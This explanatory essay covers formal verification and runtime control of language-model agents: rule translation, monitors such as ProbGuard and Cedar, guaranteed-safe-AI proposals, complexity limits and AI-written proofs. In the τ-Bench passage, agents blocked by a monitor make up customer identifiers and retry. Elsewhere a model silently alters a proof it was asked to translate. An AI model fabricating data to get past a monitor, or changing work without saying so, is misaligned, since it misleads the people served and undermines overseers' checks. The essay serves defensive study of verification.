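A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send a message, look up a record or move a machine. Suppose the hospital uses such an agent as its dispatcher. The agent reads nurses' requests, looks up patients, unlocks the drug cabinet and sends out the robot. The hospital's safety rules are in English, but a verifier needs them in a formal language. A language model could translate them, but it can produce a valid formula that means something different from the English rule.

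The corridor rule shows how small the error can be:

Original: G((person ∧ ¬corridor) → X ¬corridor)

Without X: G((person ∧ ¬corridor) → ¬corridor)

The second formula means that if a person is in the corridor and the robot is outside the corridor, then the robot is outside the corridor. Every robot satisfies this, including one that runs people over, so a model checker would report success.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and control such agents, and argues that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence is Planetarium, a benchmark for translating English into PDDL, a planning language related to STRIPS. The benchmark's software compares each translation with a correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, produced valid PDDL in 96.1 percent of cases, but only 24.8 percent of its translations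 kept the meaning of the English. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 percent.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. The difference between valid form and correct meaning is more lasting, because software can check the form of any translation, but to check the meaning it needs a correct translation to compare with, which a hospital that needs a translation does not have. Some tools reduce the problem by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into short ones, but Dantas and colleagues found no method that guarantees a correct translation. A designer can also test a formula on examples. Testing the shorter corridor formula on the hasty run would expose the mistake, because the formula accepts that run and the hospital wants to forbid it.

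### Checking actions while the agent runs

Runtime verification checks each action as the agent proposes it, so it does not require a model of the language model. It can detect violations of the corridor rule but not of the delivery rule, because a late delivery still satisfies the delivery rule.

One such system, ProbGuard, builds a Markov chain, a transition system with probabilities, from records of earlier runs. During a new run it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this exceeds a threshold. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent in a study of household agents, which still completed 80.4 percent of their tasks. In driving simulations it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. The probabilities come from past runs, so they may be wrong for an agent that meets new situations or uses a newer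 language model.

Preventing unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent does its job. One study used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's policies. A monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a step, the agents often made up customer identifiers and tried again, which left them stuck. The survey calls this loss of task success the "verifier tax". The study tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models were weak at the tasks.

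Agent-C avoided the verifier tax in its own tests. It checks a tool call while the language model is still writing it and steers the model towards a call that the rules allow, instead of blocking the action and leaving the agent to find another route by itself. Conformance to the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed 70.6 percent of its tasks, up from 66.1 percent. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks and used different models from the τ-Bench study, so they do not settle how large the verifier tax has to be.

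Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in any of these numbers. They graded nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine, and seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies would probably find substantially different figures. The translation percentages, the results for ProbGuard and the verifier tax all received this grade because each rests on one or two studies of narrow tasks. Three of the survey's authors later repeated the search and agreed on ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

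### Small languages for rules on tool calls

AgentSpec and Cedar are small languages for writing rules about actions. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. For example, a rule could stop the dispatcher's call to unlock the drug cabinet if no nurse is present. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

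Amazon developed Cedar for access control in ordinary software, and it also suits agents' tool calls. The same rule in Cedar is:

`forbid (principal, action == Action::"unlock", resource == Cabinet::"drugs") unless { context.nurse_present };`

The principal is whoever makes the call, and the context holds other facts about the call. Cedar refuses every call that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. The language has no loops or user-defined functions, so each decision finishes quickly. Software can translate a whole set of rules into a logical formula that a solver can always decide. If the hospital rewrites its rules, the solver can determine whether the new version permits any call that the old one refused and, if so, give an example. For rules written in a general programming language, no algorithm could do this in every case.

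Such an analysis assumes that the language model may propose any call, just as AJPF allows any sensor input, so it does not require examining the model's internals. A proof that no call can unlock the cabinet without a nurse therefore holds for every language model, however large or unreliable. The proof assumes that every call passes through the checker and that *nurse_present* is true only when a nurse is there.

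The same idea works for workflows whose steps are fixed in advance. AgentProof turns a workflow into a graph in which the language model may choose any available branch, then checks rules about the order of steps. Dantas and colleagues report that 55 percent of the 18 workflows tested broke a rule requiring human approval, and that the tool checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. AgentProof cannot check an agent that plans as it goes.

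Many harms cannot be described in terms of single tool calls. A Cedar rule can require a correct dose only if the request contains the patient's prescription and the prescription is right. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so if the dispatcher is allowed to read a patient's file and to send messages, it can send the file to a stranger. To prevent this, other software has to record that the agent has read a file and include that fact in later requests. No rule on tool calls can check whether the agent's medical advice is true, and a rule that only forbids actions cannot make the agent deliver anything.

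The survey's comparison of seven systems shows the same pattern. Most cover the order of actions and the safety of tools. None fully checks whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, though false identifiers were the main problem in the τ-Bench study. Only one covers harm that arises between agents, and only partly.

Verification is also limited when agents negotiate. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions whose rules make honest bidding every bidder's best strategy. One language model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one. The theorem about honest bidding assumes that a bidder acts in its own best interest, which software can't establish by checking that a bid has the right form and arrives in turn.

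### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend proofs from tool calls to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

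The 12-state hospital already has this structure, with the transition system as world model, the corridor rule as specification and a model checker as verifier. The proposal would extend it to much more capable AI and much larger parts of the world. The verifier would not always have to analyze the network, because an AI could propose a plan or a simpler controller together with a proof, and the system would use the plan or controller only if the verifier accepted the proof.

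Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that we have nothing like a complete set of rules for the physical world. He argued that the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. To prove that an AI's output cannot help cause a pandemic, for example, people would need a model of human biology far beyond any that exists. They would also need detailed measurements of the present state of the world, which better AI does not by itself provide. A proof that comes with a machine is also worth little unless somebody inspects the machine, because its owner could have changed the hardware or software.

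Supporters answer that a world model does not have to be exact if it allows for everything that might happen, as a sound abstraction does, or if it includes accurate bounds on its uncertainty. They also argue that designers can begin in areas such as electricity networks, where engineers already rely on good models. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that hardware could refuse to run any program without a proof that it obeys certain rules. Much of that proof would be about software, which is easier to describe than biology.

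These answers are convincing where people can define the harm, such as an overloaded power line, in terms of a system they understand. They are less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything. A world model that allowed for everything those conversations might cause would include disasters, so the verifier would reject every useful assistant. Dickson's point about inspection still applies in both cases, though regulators are used to inspecting machines.

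Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding this approach in 2024, with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The control tasks in VNN-COMP are a very small working example, with a known model of motion, an exact safety condition and an automatic verifier, but they describe the world with at most six numbers. For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues found in 2026 that no system offers formally grounded guarantees about the safety of whole tasks. AI that writes proofs is greatly reducing the work of verification, but it helps less with building the world model and writing the specification.

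## Does worst-case hardness rule out verification in practice?

A hardness theorem describes the worst input of each size, but a hospital needs an answer only about its own robot. Some of these theorems are unconditional, while others depend on conjectures that may be false.

| Barrier | What it depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Nothing unproved | Verifying arbitrary Golog programs; ATL with partial observation and perfect recall |
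| Hardness for EXPTIME or a higher class | Nothing unproved | CTL satisfiability; ATL on compact descriptions; LTL synthesis |
| Hardness for NP or PSPACE | The conjecture that P differs from NP, or from PSPACE | Bounds on the output of ReLU networks; LTL satisfiability and model checking |
| Lower limits on exact running times | Stronger conjectures, some of them refuted in 2026 | The claim that propositional satisfiability takes exponential time |

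### Limits that no discovery can remove

The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems in EXPTIME are outside P. Consider a program D that takes the text of another program, M, as input. If the text has length n, D runs M on M's own text for at most 2ⁿ steps, so D needs only exponential time. D outputs "no" if M outputs "yes" within that limit, and "yes" otherwise. Suppose a program Q always gave the same output as D, but in polynomial time. With enough blank lines added to its text, Q would finish on that text within 2ⁿ steps, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. D would then give the opposite output from Q, which contradicts the assumption.

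No EXPTIME-hard problem, such as checking ATL on compact descriptions, has a polynomial-time algorithm, because that algorithm could also be used to solve D's problem in polynomial time, which is impossible. More capable AI cannot change this, but it may be able to handle the particular models people want to check.

No comparable argument separates P from NP, or even from PSPACE, so someone could in principle still find a polynomial-time algorithm for LTL model checking. Anthropic's November 2026 proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP leaves the original question open. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary programs. He considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine".

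### The refuted hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability might take far less than exponential time. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which rules this out. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three parts each, such as a ∨ b ∨ ¬c. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for n variables. A stronger version (SETH) adds that the best possible time approaches 2ⁿ as the clauses get longer.

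Researchers have derived many other lower bounds from these two hypotheses. One example concerns the problem of finding k robots in a large fleet that can all communicate directly with one another. If ETH is true, no algorithm solves this problem much faster than trying every group of k.

OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026. For n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length, its algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in time

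(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant factor. For large enough n, the second exponent is smaller than cn for every c > 0, so both hypotheses are false. A Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies checked their results in Lean. A month later, Mazor and Pass published an elementary proof of only 18 pages, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes. They used ChatGPT extensively, but the main ideas were their own.

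The refutation does not make 3-SAT tractable. Cook points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The result also doesn't extend to all NP problems. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The lower bounds that researchers derived from ETH may still be true, but they no longer have proofs.

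The exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. With a hidden constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, it would still be 97 percent of n for a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than try every assignment. The version in the main text tries every assignment for any input with fewer than 2 to the power of ten billion variables. A faster version in an appendix does so for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a larger input. Searching for a bug 35 steps deep in a system of ten robots takes at least 1,116 variables, so either version might have to try about 10³³⁶ assignments.

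The refutation of ETH therefore means that researchers can no longer cite it to show that an algorithm for checking agents has the best possible exponent, but it doesn't give them a usable method for verification. LTL satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete, and checking ATL on compact descriptions is still provably outside P.

The refutation is also a reason to be cautious about conjectures that rest mainly on failed attempts to disprove them. Two others were refuted in the same month: that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in time n to a power below 2, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points takes time of about n³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier, which gave the many failed attempts as one reason to believe both conjectures. The draft also noted that a fast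 algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, which makes such an algorithm harder to believe in, and that neither of these two problems has a comparable theorem behind it. P ≠ NP therefore has better support than the two conjectures had, though it is still unproved.

### How solvers learn from conflicts

The SAT solvers behind bounded model checking take exponential time in the worst case, yet they regularly solve formulas with a million variables from chip design and software verification. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

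Suppose the hospital wants a solver to plan a day's deliveries. The plan has to obey thousands of rules, including these three:

- A blood sample has to travel in the cool box.
- If the sample and the clean linen go on the same trip, the robot needs its upper shelf.
- If the cool box and the linen are both on board, there is no room for the upper shelf.

The solver alternates between guessing and working out what its guesses imply:

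1. It guesses that the sample goes on the first trip. The first rule then puts the cool box on that trip too.
2. It makes 20 guesses about other trips.
3. It guesses that the linen also goes on the first trip. The second rule now requires the upper shelf and the third forbids it.
4. It traces this conflict back through the rules and finds that only two guesses contributed to it. It therefore adds a new rule, that the sample and the linen cannot both go on the first trip.
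5. It discards the 20 irrelevant guesses and returns to the first one. The new rule immediately moves the linen to another trip.

A solver that only reversed its latest guess could run into the same conflict about a million times, once for every combination of the 20 irrelevant guesses. Each learned rule follows from the original rules, so it never excludes a valid plan. If the solver derives a contradiction, no plan exists, and the learned rules form a proof that a much simpler program can check.

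This works well when conflicts involve only a few facts, as they often do in designs built from separate parts. But theorists cannot fully explain why solvers succeed so often, and solvers fail on some small formulas. One such formula states that 21 robots each have their own charging bay, although there are only 20 bays. It has just 420 variables, and a person can tell that it is unsatisfiable by counting. Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this kind, the shortest proof by resolution, the form of reasoning behind clause learning, grows exponentially with the number of bays. To avoid this, a solver needs a separate method for counting. Solvers also fail on formulas that encode the factoring of large numbers.

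No one can reliably predict a solver's running time from the size of a formula. A small change to the robot's program may turn a check that took seconds into one that takes days. A designer can sometimes work around this by rewriting the program or trying another solver, but a hospital that plans to verify every software update has no guarantee that the next check will finish.

### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

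Many proofs about software are beyond a SAT solver, and people used to write them by hand. The proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem.

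Claude's proofs began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Each test contains an entry point into the library and a definition of failure. The project turned the tests into specifications by requiring each one to succeed on every input instead of a random sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the result, which the table compares with seL4's.

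| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | Machine code for RISC-V processors |
| Property | The kernel does exactly what its specification requires | The test program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Inputs | All | All inputs under 64 MB, at 239 entry points |
| Main assumptions of the original proof | The compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code are correct | The models of the processor and of Linux are accurate |

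There are about 2 to the power of half a billion inputs under 64 MB, so testing could not replace these proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

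The two projects proved very different things, so comparing their effort overstates the gain. A library that reads a prescription and returns ten times the correct dose can still satisfy the no-crash property. The proofs also don't cover code that the tests never reach, or versions of the libraries compiled for other processors. Claude has also proved stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

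Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a Linux process that runs an x86 program from start to finish, and believes it is the first published. Like the SafeJIT theorem, this proof does not depend on the compiler. However, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people still have to trust large models of the processor and the operating system. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties that somebody has proved.

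### Why one proof can be easier than a decision

A search for a proof about one library is allowed to fail, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out. Real libraries also differ from the programs in undecidability proofs, which run an arbitrary computation before they misbehave. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, such as "the counter never exceeds the length of the list", and proving it correct often means finding that reason and stating it exactly. If the search fails because of a bug, the programmer can fix the code and try again, whereas an algorithm for the general problem must give an answer for each program as written.

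Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes mistakes when writing proofs, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. Finding a proof of limited length is an NP problem, so a fast algorithm for NP would find every proof that isn't too long. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow observes that AI now finds many such proofs even though nobody has that algorithm. In 2022, he had thought that even filling in the details of a research paper's informal proofs was a long way off for AI.

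Better proof search can succeed quickly only where a short proof exists. LTL synthesis is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, and some of those problems are outside NP, so LTL synthesis is outside NP too. It would be in NP if every specification that some program can satisfy had a short, easily checked proof that such a program exists. Some of these specifications therefore have no such proof for people or AI to find.

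### The right theorem

A proof checker cannot determine whether the specification or the model is right, so Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that these become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for software that translates mathematics into Lean. The input deliberately stated that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, although the correct value is 45. The translator made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and the false statement becomes provable. A robot's specification can fail in the same way. If a designer mistakenly assumes that a corridor is both always occupied and clear infinitely often, every program satisfies the specification.

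Such failures are common in the studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite. In one, an AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled for 89.5 percent of a set of graduate-level theorems, but only 60.5 percent matched the original. In another, language models wrote TLA+ specifications of existing systems. The syntax was almost always correct, but the specifications scored only about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

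A dispute about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a formal proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. The equations describe the flow of fluids, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can break down in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found differences between OpenAI's written proof and its Lean version. In one lemma, for example, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker bound. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the model silently replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

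Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code establishes the theorem, but conclude that a Lean proof provides no assurance about the written argument. That limitation matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the argument or reuse its lemmas. It matters less for software, because a hospital, for example, needs only the final guarantee, which any valid proof can establish.

An error in the statement of the theorem is much more serious. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, Bill Gasarch considers this the main risk because Lean may then verify a different theorem from the one people intended. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system whose AI agent checks for this in both directions. The agent first finds the part of the Lean statement that expresses each clause of the English theorem, then looks for anything in the Lean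 statement that the English does not contain, such as an additional assumption. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies a similar test to individual steps of a proof. These checks help, but they depend on an AI's judgement. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the other worst-case results, this does not prevent anyone from checking a particular statement. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider published a comparison of its Lean statement about ETH with the intended result, finding the statement correct, though with a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's. Szeider was quick because ETH fits into one sentence and had been in print since 1999. "The program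 does not crash" is similarly short and suits all 123 libraries. A hospital has no such standard statement of what its robot should do. If the nurses and the fire officer disagree about when the robot may enter the corridor, they have to settle that before anyone can check a formal translation.
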